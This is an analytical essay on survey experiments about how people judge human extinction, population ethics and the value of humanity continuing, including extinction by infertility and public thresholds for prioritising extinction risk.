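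Schubert and colleagues could have tested several of these explanations by adding their reminder about the long term to the sterilization condition. If the share had risen to 70% or 80%, it would suggest that most people care about the lost future but base their answer on it only when fewer people die and they are reminded of it. If it had stayed near 39%, short-sightedness would be a poor explanation. Some participants may believe that extinction is no worse than the harm it does to living people. Like other equivalence theorists, they would choose the first difference for any h above zero.

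### A comparison of gaps

The experiment didn't test whether people consider extinction by infertility less bad than catastrophic extinction, although they may well do. Each participant saw one kind of catastrophe and compared two gaps within it. Nobody said how bad either ending was or compared universal sterility with universal death.

We can learn little about this from the answers, as a made-up example shows. Anna and Ben both rate the badness of killing 80% of people at 80 and of killing everyone at 110. Going from no deaths to 80% adds 80, while going from 80% to everyone adds only 30, so neither finds extinction uniquely bad in the control version.

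When the catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them, Anna rates the badness of the 80% catastrophe at 10 and the 100% catastrophe at 40. Ben rates them at 60 and 130, because he thinks a long decline without children would be the cruellest way for humanity to end. Both now find the second difference greater, so they would give identical answers in the experiment, even though Anna considers extinction by infertility much less bad than catastrophic extinction and Ben considers it worse.

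The results suggest that, at least in Britain, extinction stands out more from near-extinction when the catastrophe doesn't kill anyone. Schubert and colleagues take this as support for their explanation that people feel strongly for the victims. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the harm to the victims is really what changed.

### What else changed along with the deaths

The sterilization version changed humanity's prospects of recovery. If a catastrophe makes 80% of people sterile instead of killing them, everyone is still alive to run the farms and power stations. The fertile fifth would number 1.6 billion, though many would be too old or too young to have children. Despite the obstacles to forming fertile couples, some participants probably found this recovery much easier to believe in. In the formula, q rises and h falls, and either change makes people more likely to judge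 the second difference greater. The rise in Britain might therefore be due as much to greater confidence in recovery as to weaker feelings about the victims.

Universal sterility would also eventually leave no younger adults to support the old, a hardship that partial sterility largely avoids. Sixty-five years after the catastrophe, the youngest people would be about 65, and they would have to grow the food, repair the water pipes and nurse those in their nineties. If 20% of people had remained fertile, some younger adults could help. The harm to the living therefore jumps when nobody is left fertile, rather than growing in proportion to the number of sterile people.

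If this extra harm is A, the second difference is greater when A + X > 0.6hD. A participant with no interest in future generations, for whom X is zero, could still find extinction uniquely bad because of what the last people would go through. So some of the extra people who chose the second difference may have been thinking of lonely old people with nobody to look after them, rather than of the lost future. The experimenters could have removed this uncertainty by adding one sentence, for example that machines would provide good care for everyone until the end.

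Schubert's assumption that the lost future is as bad as in the control version is also questionable. Infertility gives humanity another century to finish some projects and record what it knows. A century is very short compared with millions of years, but people who care mostly about a dignified ending might think it matters. If so, X is smaller for infertility, and the experiment understates the effect of removing the deaths alone.

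### Features that both versions share

In the sterilization condition, the sterility is also sudden, nobody chooses it, and the text calls it a catastrophe. That word alone could persuade people that it must be very bad. The control version has these features too, so they can't explain the rise. But because of them, we can't infer how the same participants would judge other ways of dying out, such as a slow fall in birth rates or a shared decision to stop having children.

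The Center for Reducing Suffering names three things that people commonly associate with extinction: frustrated preferences, violated consent and lethal violence. The sterilization condition removes only the violence, since people who want children still can't have them and nobody asked for their consent. The Center imagines a world without any of the three, in which everyone strongly prefers not to have children and nobody regrets that humanity will end. The last generation is also cared for in old age, perhaps by robots that can't feel anything.

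*Not all extinctions are equal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts imaginary endings by how much suffering they involve, whether people consent, whether someone designed the process, whether it is legitimate, and whether it can be reversed. Two of its cases come close to a controlled comparison because they differ mainly in whether the last people get to live out their lives. In both, the few people left on Earth volunteer for a sterilization programme that experts have designed. The programme works with only trivial side effects in the first case, but in the second it goes wrong and everyone dies painlessly some time later.

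The essay offers no survey data, but researchers could easily turn this pair into vignettes. Participants' ratings would show how much early death matters to them when there is no violence, little pain and no thwarted wish for children. However, the people in the second case never agreed to die, which complicates the comparison. So few people are left that the number of deaths is also tiny, and the results might not carry over to a world of eight billion.

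### Painless extinction

Schubert and colleagues asked participants to compare two catastrophes directly. In scenario A, half of all people die, but the survivors' descendants restore the population to its former size and humanity lasts far into the future. In scenario B, humanity goes extinct painlessly. The researchers asked participants which scenario they would want to prevent, whether they would rather support a political party working against A or B, and which risk it would be morally right for government leaders to reduce. Participants answered on seven-point scales from "definitely A" to "definitely B".

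These questions remove the doubt about recovery that affects the main experiment, but "painless extinction" is ambiguous. If it means that people live out their lives without having children and don't suffer from this, then B is worse than A when X > 0.5D. If it means that everyone dies painlessly tomorrow, the deaths count as well, and even someone for whom X is zero should want to prevent B if they think a painless death is more than half as bad as a painful one. Two people could therefore give the same answer while picturing very different events.

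The paper describes these questions only for the 71 people devoted to reducing extinction risk, and reports their answers only in its supplementary materials. Their answers can't be taken as the public's view, because most of this group found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

Coleman and colleagues came closer to a direct rating by ordinary people when they asked 251 American participants how bad extinction would be if it happened painfully and if it happened painlessly. Participants considered painful extinction worse, but on average they still tended to think painless extinction was bad. This suggests that the public objects to more than the pain of dying.

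People's objection to a painless extinction doesn't show that they would object to extinction by infertility. A painless extinction can still cut eight billion lives short, and participants may have objected to that. Sterility spares people's lives but can cause decades of grief. Coleman and colleagues also found that most participants had assumed a catastrophe that killed all living humans and involved a great deal of suffering. The survey finding that about two-thirds of people think extinction would be bad therefore mostly reflects their views of catastrophic extinction.

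A direct test would need only four ratings on the same scale of badness: 80% of people killed, everyone killed, 80% sterile and everyone sterile. Participants should be told that humanity recovers from both 80% catastrophes. On the simple formula, killing 80% of people is worse than sterilizing them by 0.8(1 − h)D, and killing everyone is worse than sterilizing everyone by (1 − h)D, so the second gap should be 1.25 times the first. A smaller ratio would mean that people see something especially bad about a world where everyone is sterile, such as the plight of the last generation. A larger ratio might mean that they take some comfort in humanity having a century to say goodbye.

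## How people judge lives that never begin

The formula for the two differences counts a life that never begins as equal to a life cut short. Extinction by infertility puts a lot of strain on that assumption, because a sterilizing virus takes nobody's life. Let w be the weight someone gives to a life that never begins, as a fraction of the weight they give to a life cut short. The second difference is then greater when

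wF > 0.6hN.

If w is zero, no number of future people can make extinction uniquely bad. But Carl Sagan's estimate of how many people could live in the future is so large that even a tiny w is enough to make it uniquely bad. So it matters a great deal whether ordinary people think the world loses anything at all when a happy person doesn't come into existence.

### Neutrality and the asymmetry

Suppose a couple could have a third child, who would have a happy life, but they buy a boat instead. Many people feel that this doesn't make the world worse. Philosophers call this the *intuition of neutrality*, the view that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

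Now suppose a doctor tells the couple that any child they conceive this year will live in agony for a short time and then die. Almost everyone would think it bad to conceive that child. The *asymmetry* is the view that it is bad to add a person whose life would be mostly suffering, but neutral to add one whose life would be happy.

Neutrality follows naturally from the equivalence theorists' idea that nothing is bad unless it is bad for somebody. But the same idea seems to make it acceptable to create the child in agony, who would not have existed to be better off if the couple had waited. Some philosophers reply that existing can be worse for a person than never existing, but can't be better. This reply looks designed to avoid the problem, though it has serious defenders.

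Someone who accepts the asymmetry may even see some good in the sterilizing virus. Some of the billions of people whose births it prevents would have mostly suffered, and under the asymmetry the happy lives it also prevents don't count against it. A few philosophers have argued that the asymmetry therefore favours extinction, but others dispute that inference.

### One more person in the world

Jeff McMahan, who named the asymmetry, thought it matched common sense. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reported nine experiments with 5,776 participants on this and related questions. Two deal directly with adding a person.

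In Study 2a, 157 Americans read about a happiness scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss imaginable. At 0, a person feels neither good nor bad. Participants then imagined a world of one million people, all at level 0, to which one new person could be added. They rated how much better or worse the extra person would make the world "in terms of its overall value", from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Every participant rated a new person at 0 first, then one at +100 and one at −100 in random order.

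In Study 2b, each of 369 Americans rated adding only one of the two extreme newcomers, so that nobody could match one answer to the other. Half the participants imagined a starting world with no people, and the other half imagined one with ten billion neutral people. Everyone then rated adding a neutral person to the same world.

| Starting world | Very happy person added | Very unhappy person added | Neutral person added |
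| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One million people (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 | 4.23 |
| Nobody (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 | 4.25 |
| Ten billion people (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 | 4.04 |

On average, participants thought a happy newcomer made the world better and an unhappy one made it worse. The asymmetry implies that the ratings in the first column should be 4, the midpoint, but all of them are well above it. Caviola and colleagues had expected the unhappy person to move the ratings further than the happy one, but found no significant difference in either study. In the empty world, for instance, the happy person raised the rating 1.64 points above the midpoint and the unhappy person lowered it 1.62 points below.

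These are averages, so many participants could still have been neutral. The published standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers were, limit how many. At least 54% of the participants in Study 2a must have called the world with the extra happy person better, and so must at least about 70% of those who added a happy person to the empty world. If fewer had, their ratings would have had to be so high to produce the average that the answers would have been more spread out than they were. For the full world, the lower limit is only about a third. The true share is probably higher, because the limit assumes that nobody chose a 5. But the full world is the one most like ours, and the published figures are consistent with a majority being neutral about adding a happy person to it. The data are public, so the exact shares could be counted.

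*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Bruers, Treich and Reinstein, 2025) presents two commissioned reviews of the paper, one by Stijn Bruers, who works on welfare economics and ethics, and one by an anonymous economist. Both reviewers found the work valuable, but the economist, in excerpts published by David Reinstein, calls it a fallacy to turn an average of different moral positions into a statement about what "people believe". For the happy newcomer, this objection is fair within limits. There is good evidence that people reject neutrality on average, but weaker evidence for the unqualified claim that people reject it.

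We also can't infer much about the size of w from the ratings. A one-point rise on a seven-point scale shows that participants saw some value in the newcomer, but nobody rated a death on the same scale, so we can't tell how much a life that never begins matters to them compared with a life cut short. The newcomer had the best life imaginable, which most future people won't have. However, Schubert and colleagues found that people who placed more value on adding happy people also tended to think extinction worse.

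### Parents, neighbours and everyone else

Participants may have been thinking about how a new person would affect others. A blissful child delights its parents, and a person in constant misery needs looking after. Someone who sees no value or harm in a new life itself could therefore call adding the first person good and adding the second bad, solely because of their effects on others.

The empty-world ratings are the best evidence that side effects on other people don't explain the answers. Nobody in that world can enjoy the newcomer's company or pay for the newcomer's care, so if such effects were behind the answers, the ratings should have moved closer to 4. They moved further away for both the happy and the unhappy person. A simple preference for somebody existing rather than nobody can't explain the ratings either, because it should have made participants more forgiving of the unhappy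 person in the empty world, and they were harsher. Some participants may still have imagined other people there, since a life of perfect bliss without company is hard to picture.

The worry is more pressing for studies that mention parents. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Spears (2019) described a happy couple deciding whether to conceive a third child. Participants read seven possible facts in random order and said whether each should count morally in favour of having the child, count against it, or make no difference. Spears was interested in two of these facts: that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and that the child would have a life of pain, not worth living. The others, such as that the child would be good at sports, were included to get participants used to an odd sort of question.

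Nearly three-quarters of participants treated both the good life and the bad life as relevant to whether to have the child. About 15% gave the answers the asymmetry predicts, counting the bad life against having the child and calling the good life irrelevant. In a second version with a nine-point scale, 78% treated the good life as at least some reason to have the child.

In a further experiment, Spears told each participant where the child's life would fall on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The higher the step, the more often people counted the child's quality of life in favour of having the child. This was true even among good lives, with a 9 counting in favour more often than a 7, which suggests that people value joy in a new life as well as the absence of misery. But as the steps rose, the share counting quality of life in favour grew less steeply than the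 share counting it against fell. This would fit a mild asymmetry, in which happiness matters but suffering matters more. It may also just reflect how people read the ladder, since the steps may not represent equal amounts of wellbeing.

To test whether the parents' interests explained these answers, Spears repeated the ladder experiment and told some participants that the parents, their other children and everyone else apart from the baby would be just as well off either way. This made no difference to the answers. Together with the empty-world case, this makes it unlikely that effects on other people account for most of the value people see in adding a happy new person.

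Some evidence suggests that the asymmetry appeals to some people at first glance. Participants who judged the good life before seeing the bad one were more likely to call the good life irrelevant, mainly if they had done poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the ladder experiment, Spears randomly assigned people to take that test before or after the moral question, and those who took it first gave more weight to the child's happiness. He interprets this as evidence that reflection weakens the asymmetry, though solving the test's sums first may also just have made people more inclined to add things up when they reached the moral question. If he is right, a survey that asks for quick answers about childless futures will find less concern for the missing people than one that gives participants time.

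### How many happy people are enough

When w is above zero, Sagan's figure makes extinction uniquely bad only if each additional future person counts about as much as the last. Participants' answers about larger populations suggest that they don't weigh additional people this way.

In Study 3a, Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilizations, one ten times as large as the other. Both would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overcrowding. Some participants read that everyone in both civilizations was happy, and others that everyone was unhappy. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilization) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

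| Population at any one time | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a population of ten thousand happy people to one of one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. When the people were unhappy, participants preferred the smaller population, and more strongly as the numbers grew. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilization was 1.5 million (the paper's discussion rounds this to one million), less than a five-thousandth of today's world population.

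The question was about how many people should live at the same time, so the answers don't show that most people think a vast future adds almost nothing. A civilization of 1.5 million that lasts two million years, with lifetimes of a hundred years, contains 30 billion lives. That is several times the 4.8 billion that F has to exceed when w and h are both 1. Someone could think a small civilization is ideal and still want it to last a very long time, and nobody in this study had to choose between a shorter and a longer future.

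Another reason for caution is that concerns about crowding may have influenced participants' choices. The instructions ruled crowding out, and the researchers excluded participants who said they hadn't accepted this, but several people still mentioned it in their comments. Participants could also assume that other humans lived elsewhere, so those who chose a small civilization were not necessarily judging how many people there should be altogether.

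The answers suggest that the first stages of a decline might not bother people much. If one billion happy people are at least as good as ten billion, a world that shrinks from ten billion to one billion through low birth rates has lost little, provided that those who remain are happy. People who think this way would hardly mind the smaller generations that follow partial sterility, so those smaller generations may not be why most participants in the sterilization condition chose the first difference.

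An earlier study found similar results. In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, Spears (2017) asked participants to choose between smaller, richer populations and larger, poorer ones, and found that they valued both size and average income. He also asked them to rank populations of "10 billion" or "many more" people, all leading bad, good or excellent lives. According to Caviola and colleagues, 46% ranked the larger population higher when the lives were excellent, but only 35% did when they were merely good. For bad lives, 69% ranked the smaller population higher. Here, too, some participants were thinking about overpopulation. The 35% figure is still striking, because good lives are about the most we can expect for the future.

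### Small and happy, or large and less happy

This is partly because people care about a population's average happiness as well as its total. In Study 3b, participants clearly preferred 4,000 people at happiness level +60 to 6,000 at +40, although the total is the same. In Study 3c, they preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50. The preference was weaker among participants told to think long and hard than among those told to follow their gut.

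For someone who cares only about average happiness, a shrinking population is no loss if the remaining people are as happy as before. In an extinction by infertility they probably wouldn't be, since the last people would likely be old, lonely and short of help. Once they die, the average is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Average happiness therefore can't be used to judge how bad an empty planet would be, and anyone who thinks it would be terrible must also care about something else.

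People's judgments also depend on the balance of happiness and suffering. In Study 1a, participants said on average that about 76% of a world's people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. A high figure is unsurprising there, because happiness was described as feeling like falling in love and unhappiness as feeling like torture. When Study 1c made both mild and equally intense, the average was still 62%, although the most common answer was 51%. Someone who expects the share of happy people in the future to fall below their own threshold has little reason to regret that those people will never exist, and might even think the virus is a good thing.

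"Population ethical intuitions" found that people give suffering more weight than happiness when they judge a whole population, but not when they judge the addition of one person. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) notes this apparent contradiction and thinks the paper missed a possible explanation. The study asked participants what share of people must be happy for a world to be positive overall, and their answer was 62%. If it had asked what share must be *unhappy* for a world to be negative overall, they might have said 62% again. That would mean they weigh happiness and suffering equally and see worlds between the two thresholds as neither clearly good nor clearly bad. On this reading, most participants would be indifferent to a future in which 55% of people are happy, rather than think it would be better if nobody lived.

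### Whether the answers would survive a different question

Bruers has only "weak confidence" in the finding that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their answers to depend on the available options. Adding a happy stranger to the world looks good when the alternative is to add nobody, but it may look worse when a third option is to make existing people happier. That third option is usually available in real life, since parents who have another child spend money and attention that could have gone to the children they already have.

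Study 3d supports him. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at +10, who would live too far away ever to meet them. They tended to prefer the smaller population, even though they had accepted that a life at +10 is worth living. Yet when asked in general terms, participants mildly agreed that it is good for happy people to come into existence even if they are less happy than the current average (4.85 on a scale with a midpoint of 4). Of those asked about happy people, 27% favoured adding them in the general question but not in the concrete choice. When the existing population was at −100, participants tended to prefer that 1,000 people at −90 be added, which raises the average but nearly doubles the total suffering.

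In Studies 2a and 2b, the existing people all had a happiness of 0 and the newcomer had +100. People seem to favor adding someone much more when that person is happier than average, so this design probably led them to judge adding the happy person more favorably. A child about as happy as everyone else would be more typical of the generations that a virus would prevent, but no one has tested that case.

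In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"* (2025), an anonymous economist is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that happiness scores leave out much of what makes human lives go well. The economist also wonders whether participants were expressing moral intuitions or answering more or less at random once the questions had forced them to think like utilitarians. Study 3b gives some support to this doubt, since fewer than half of its participants recognized that the two populations had the same total happiness. But Study 2b required no arithmetic, and fewer than 2% of participants chose to reply that the question made no sense or that they didn't know. Random answers also would not have produced opposite ratings for happy and unhappy newcomers. The simple judgments about one person therefore seem much more reliable than the comparisons between civilizations.

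All of these participants were Americans on survey websites. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none. He recommends repeating the work around the world with differently worded questions.

### From a good outcome to a duty

Even if the world is better with one more happy person in it, a couple who could have had a happy child and didn't may have done nothing wrong. It would also be good if more people gave a kidney to a stranger, but few of us blame people who don't. To conclude that the couple did wrong, we need a further premise, for example that people must always bring about the best outcome they can, however much they have to sacrifice. Total utilitarians accept something like that. Others can say that pregnancy, birth and twenty years of care are a lot to demand of anyone.

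The experiments don't settle whether people think anyone has a duty to create happy people. Spears asked only what counts as a reason, and points out that there can be a reason to have a child even though it is permissible not to. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may consider it good but not required to create a happy person, and forbidden to create an unhappy one. If so, people would treat happy and unhappy lives asymmetrically when judging what someone may do, even though they didn't when judging how good the world is. Caviola and colleagues didn't test this, but in preliminary studies participants demanded a higher proportion of happiness before they would push a button to create a population than when they judged the population's value. Differences in wording may explain part of that gap.

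Blaming the last generation requires an even longer argument. If a virus made everyone sterile, the last people would have had no choice, and only whoever released it could have done wrong. If everyone freely decided against having children, each couple could say that one more child would not have saved humanity, because that child would have grown up with nobody to start a family with. Only a large group acting together could have kept the species going. A critic must therefore claim either that a group can have a duty that none of its members has alone, or that each person had a duty to contribute to a common effort. Neither claim follows from the value of one more happy life. Palazzi's appeal to gratitude and fairness towards ancestors might support the second claim, even for someone who thinks adding new people is neither good nor bad.

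## The value people place on humanity continuing

The further loss in the formulas above, X, includes the weighted future lives, wF. It may also include C, the value people place on humanity continuing, whoever is alive and however happy they are. Someone might hold this value because they think people owe it to their ancestors to keep humanity going, or just because they think it would be a shame for the human story to stop. To find out whether C is above zero, researchers have to vary how long humanity lasts while keeping the number of people and their happiness the same.

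### A longer history or a larger one

In one comparison from *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, humanity consists either of one million people at a time for 300,000 years or of one billion people at a time for 300 years. Both options come to 300 billion years of human life, or three billion people if everyone lives to a hundred, so anyone who cares only about the total happiness of future people should have no preference.

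Participants preferred the longer history. The researchers think this supports their hypothesis that people want humanity to exist for a long time, beyond wanting future people to live long and happy lives. Their abstract doesn't report how many people took part or how strong the preference was.

The two histories also differ in how many people live at once, and this could explain the result. Suppose someone scores a history by

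a log P + b log T,

where P is the population at any one time and T is the number of years. For a person who cares only about the total, a = b, because the score then depends only on P × T. The longer history has a thousandth of the population and a thousand times the duration, so it wins whenever b is greater than a. That could be because b is large, which would mean that people value duration. It could also be because a is close to zero or negative, which would mean that they see little good in a large population.

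In the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, the median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million, very close to the population of the longer history. In *The long term future*, an attitude survey of 403 college-educated Americans published on the Effective Altruism Forum, respondents chose between civilizations of one billion and ten billion people, both lasting a million years. On average they slightly preferred the smaller one (3.56 on a scale where 4 meant no preference). Many of the 74 who strongly preferred it mentioned resources or crowding, although they had been told that neither would be a problem. People who prefer smaller populations might choose a million people over a billion regardless of how long each civilization would last.

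A better test would use populations so small that people want them to be larger. For example, participants could choose between a population of ten thousand that lasts 300 years and a population of one thousand that lasts 3,000 years. If they still chose the longer history, a dislike of crowds couldn't be the reason.

Another part of the attitude survey gives some support to the idea that people value humanity continuing. Before answering, respondents read a passage arguing that humanity should create as many wonderful lives as it can, without making existing people worse off, and should eventually spread beyond the solar system. Seventy-five of them strongly hoped that humanity would spread to other solar systems. When they explained why, 28 said that it was needed for survival, and only one said that more people would get to exist, even though the passage had argued for creating more people.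 However, respondents weren't asked how bad extinction would be, and people who are keen on space travel may not be typical.

### Scheffler's infertile world

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, considers how people would react if they knew that they would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He predicts that most would be deeply dismayed. He thinks few would be indifferent on the grounds that they wouldn't be alive to see it, and few would weigh the pros and cons, although the asteroid would end torture and injustice as well as joy and friendship.

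They would also lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher might see little point in going on, because a cure may be decades away and would not help anyone for long. Scheffler expects people to lose interest in much political activism, in keeping up traditions, and perhaps in writing and scholarship, which people usually do with an audience in mind. He doubts that people would be as keen to have children who would die no later than thirty days after them.

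Some of this dismay would be about the violent deaths of the people one loves. To exclude that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can live out their life, but people become listless and depressed. They even lose interest in sex, so the government, still hoping the infertility is temporary, opens porn shops to revive that interest.

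Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that if no new people were going to be born, people would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. By "afterlife" he means that other people go on living after one's own death. He uses the conjecture to argue that people are less selfish than we tend to think. Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, and people don't treat this as a catastrophe, but they would if there were going to be no new births. He concludes that in some respects the birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

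*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar contrast in an economic model of impatience, the preference for having things sooner. In the model, the risk of human extinction always makes people more impatient, while having children can at least partly offset the effect of their own risk of dying. This result is theoretical and doesn't show that people behave this way. The effect of extinction risk would also be small at the levels most people believe in. A 5% chance of extinction per century is about 0.05% per year, which is lower than a typical forty-year-old's annual risk of dying.

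### Would people really lose interest?

Scheffler's conjecture is a prediction about behaviour and could be wrong. He admits that guesses about how people would react are unreliable and impossible to verify. He restricts his claims mainly to people who, like him, don't believe in an afterlife, and he doesn't say that all of them would react alike.

A critic can accept that people would be badly shaken and still think the infertile world shows the opposite of what Scheffler claims. People would still have friends, music and philosophy, and they could come to value different things. A medical researcher could stop looking for cures that are decades away and look after the old instead. The scenario may disturb us for other reasons, such as the loneliness of the very last people. Scheffler can't rely on the asteroid scenario instead, because he needs the infertile world to show that people's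 dismay isn't only about the deaths of those they love.

The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, also doubted that people would lose interest in things they value for their own sake. Frankfurt thought that a painter could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous painting even if hardly anyone would be around to see it. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, replies that people can value philosophy or painting without caring about producing more of it themselves. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink shortly after his death, and suspects that most people there wouldn't bother to write a response to Scheffler, since creative work is usually hard and people do it partly to have others appreciate it.

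This may be true of philosophers, but it does little to show that people would stop gardening or playing football with their friends. People in the infertile world would also still have an audience for several decades. Altshuler anticipates this point about the audience and suggests that people want lasting approval because without it they can't tell whether their work was good or merely fashionable. He also notes that protecting the African rhino from humans until no humans are left might become more urgent if humanity were dying out.

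Scheffler suggests that even simple pleasures might be less rewarding if humanity were about to end. We think of a good novel or an excellent meal as part of a good life, and he suggests that our idea of a good life may depend on seeing that life as part of a long chain of generations. But he calls this only a possibility, and his conjecture requires only that people lose interest in "many" activities. Unless he says roughly how many, and which ones, almost any reaction except cheerfulness would be compatible with it.

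Scheffler's view would be easy to test in part. Researchers could randomly assign participants to imagine either the infertile world or an ordinary future, then ask how much they would want to do each of twenty activities. If Scheffler is right, people imagining the infertile world should give much lower ratings to cancer research and somewhat lower ratings to gardening. The experiment would measure only what people expect to feel, and people tend to overestimate how long bad events will make them miserable, but a clear result would still be better than the philosophers' guesses. Published experiments of this kind are hard to find.

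The closest study may be one led by Uri Lifshin, reported by PsyPost. The researchers expected that people would be less troubled by a scientific article predicting the end of the world if they believed in an immortal soul. According to PsyPost, this belief makes people more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios. That fits Scheffler's decision to set believers aside, but accepting that the world will end is different from continuing to enjoy one's work.

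### For humanity's sake or for their own

Lifshin's explanation is that news of the world's end undermines unbelievers' own sense of immortality. Altshuler similarly thinks that people care about humanity's future because it gives them a degree of personal survival, through others who carry on what they began. If Altshuler is right, Scheffler has not shown that people are less selfish than we assume. Whether AI systems could also carry on what people began is a separate question.

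Altshuler also objects to the way Scheffler compares people's own deaths with the end of humanity. People have always known that they will die, so they choose projects that suit a short life, including many that others can finish, but the end of humanity takes them by surprise. A fair comparison would involve immortals who suddenly learn that they will die, such as one who had set out to record the extinction of every star and would presumably be devastated.

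Scheffler considers a related objection, that the infertile world is so depressing only because people had expected humanity to go on. He replies that a generation that grew up knowing it was the last would lack confidence in its activities from the start. But a last generation might find projects that suit its short future, if mortals can find projects that suit a short life. Neither philosopher has evidence about such a generation.

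This dispute affects what C would mean. If humanity's continuing matters to people only because it gives meaning to their own lives, the end of humanity harms them, and even an equivalence theorist can count that harm. C would then not be a value that people place on humanity apart from anyone's welfare. A planned follow-up to the longer-or-larger experiment was to test whether people prefer the longer history because it gives them a greater sense of personal meaning, but its results are hard to find. Another test would set both histories on a distant planet in the distant past. If participants still preferred the longer one, it could hardly be because it gave meaning to their own work.

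### How likely extinction would have to be

In five studies with 2,147 American and Chinese participants, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely people think extinction is and how much priority they give to preventing it. The median estimate for roughly the next hundred years was 5% in the United States and 15% in China. Some people gave very high figures, which raised the averages to between 15% and 23%. The difference between the two countries was not statistically significant.

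The researchers also asked how likely extinction would need to be this century for preventing it to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median was 30% in the first American study and 40% in the Chinese one. In two later American studies, the medians were 20% and 22% among participants who received no special instruction. Most participants gave a threshold above their own estimate of the risk, including 71% in the first American study and 64% in the Chinese one.

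These thresholds are very high. With eight billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths, even without counting people who might have lived later. Few participants probably worked this out.

The five studies did not all describe extinction in the same way.

| Study | Participants | Description of extinction | Causes mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a (2022) | 185 Americans | Extinction in general terms | Participants also ranked specific risks by likelihood |
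| 1b (2023) | 143 Chinese | Extinction in general terms | None stated in the article |
| 2 (2024) | 251 Americans | Humanity goes extinct, so that no human being will ever live again | None in the main questions |
| 3 (2023) | 1,000 Americans | An event that would certainly kill the world's entire population | Nuclear war, an asteroid, advanced AI or an engineered pandemic, as examples in later questions |
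| 4 (2023) | 568 Americans | Extinction in general terms | The same four examples |

The description in Study 2 covers extinction by infertility, but most participants pictured a catastrophe. Study 3 explicitly described a catastrophe, and all four examples in Studies 3 and 4 suggest one. The thresholds therefore apply to catastrophic extinction, and we can't assume that people would give the same answers about a slow decline in births.

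### Attempts to change people's priorities

In Study 3, Coleman and colleagues tried to make people notice how much is at stake. Before answering the question about extinction, one group said how high the risk of everyone in a city of one million dying would have to be for reducing it to become the top priority. Someone who answers 20% is treating 200,000 expected deaths as enough to make a risk the top priority. A 0.0025% risk to eight billion people also means 200,000 expected deaths, so to be consistent this person should give a threshold for extinction no higher than that.

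The exercise lowered the median threshold for extinction, but only from 20% to 9.5%. Participants then chose between reducing extinction risks and addressing five current issues, such as health care and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction risks). The average was 0.54 without the exercise and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

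Coleman and colleagues infer that people don't base their priorities mainly on such thresholds. But the study was probably too small to detect the change we should expect if they did. The exercise lowered the share of people whose threshold was above their own estimate, by about 12 percentage points. If that 12% had each raised their priority rating by a full point, the average would have risen by only 0.12, which is within the margin of error of about 0.18 either way.

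In Study 4, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences, with examples such as a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands of people. Most understood the method, with 85% solving at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told the group to use it when answering the questions about extinction. The training made no noticeable difference to their thresholds or priorities. It did lower their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more of them considered extinction too unlikely to be the top priority.

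The researchers suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, or may have fairly fixed priorities. The last suggestion fits badly with the difference between the two studies. Without any exercise or training, participants in Study 3 leaned towards preventing extinction (0.54), while those in Study 4 leaned towards current issues (−0.68). This gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times the gap the city exercise produced. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so the people may have differed. But those in Study 3 had just read about an event that would certainly kill everybody, and this may have influenced them more than an argument would.

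### Very bad, but one priority among several

Americans in Study 2 rated the badness of extinction at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but they ranked preventing it sixth among eight issues. Both answers can be sincere, because the importance of working on a problem depends on how much the work would achieve as well as on how bad the problem is.

Suppose a programme would lower the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If only people alive today count, a health programme of the same cost that was certain to save a million lives would be better. But if each of Sagan's 500 trillion future lives has even a ten-thousandth of the weight of a present one, the first programme gains the equivalent of five million more lives and becomes the better choice. People who give future lives hardly any weight, or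 who doubt that spending would reduce the risk even this much, have good reason to put health care first. Most of the public doesn't find extinction uniquely bad without prompting, so many people may well reason this way.

In Study 1a, 92% of participants said that humanity could act to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. Participants in Study 4 agreed more moderately, averaging 4.9 out of 7, that society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century. In Study 2, people had much more faith in governments (5.8) than in typical citizens (3.0).

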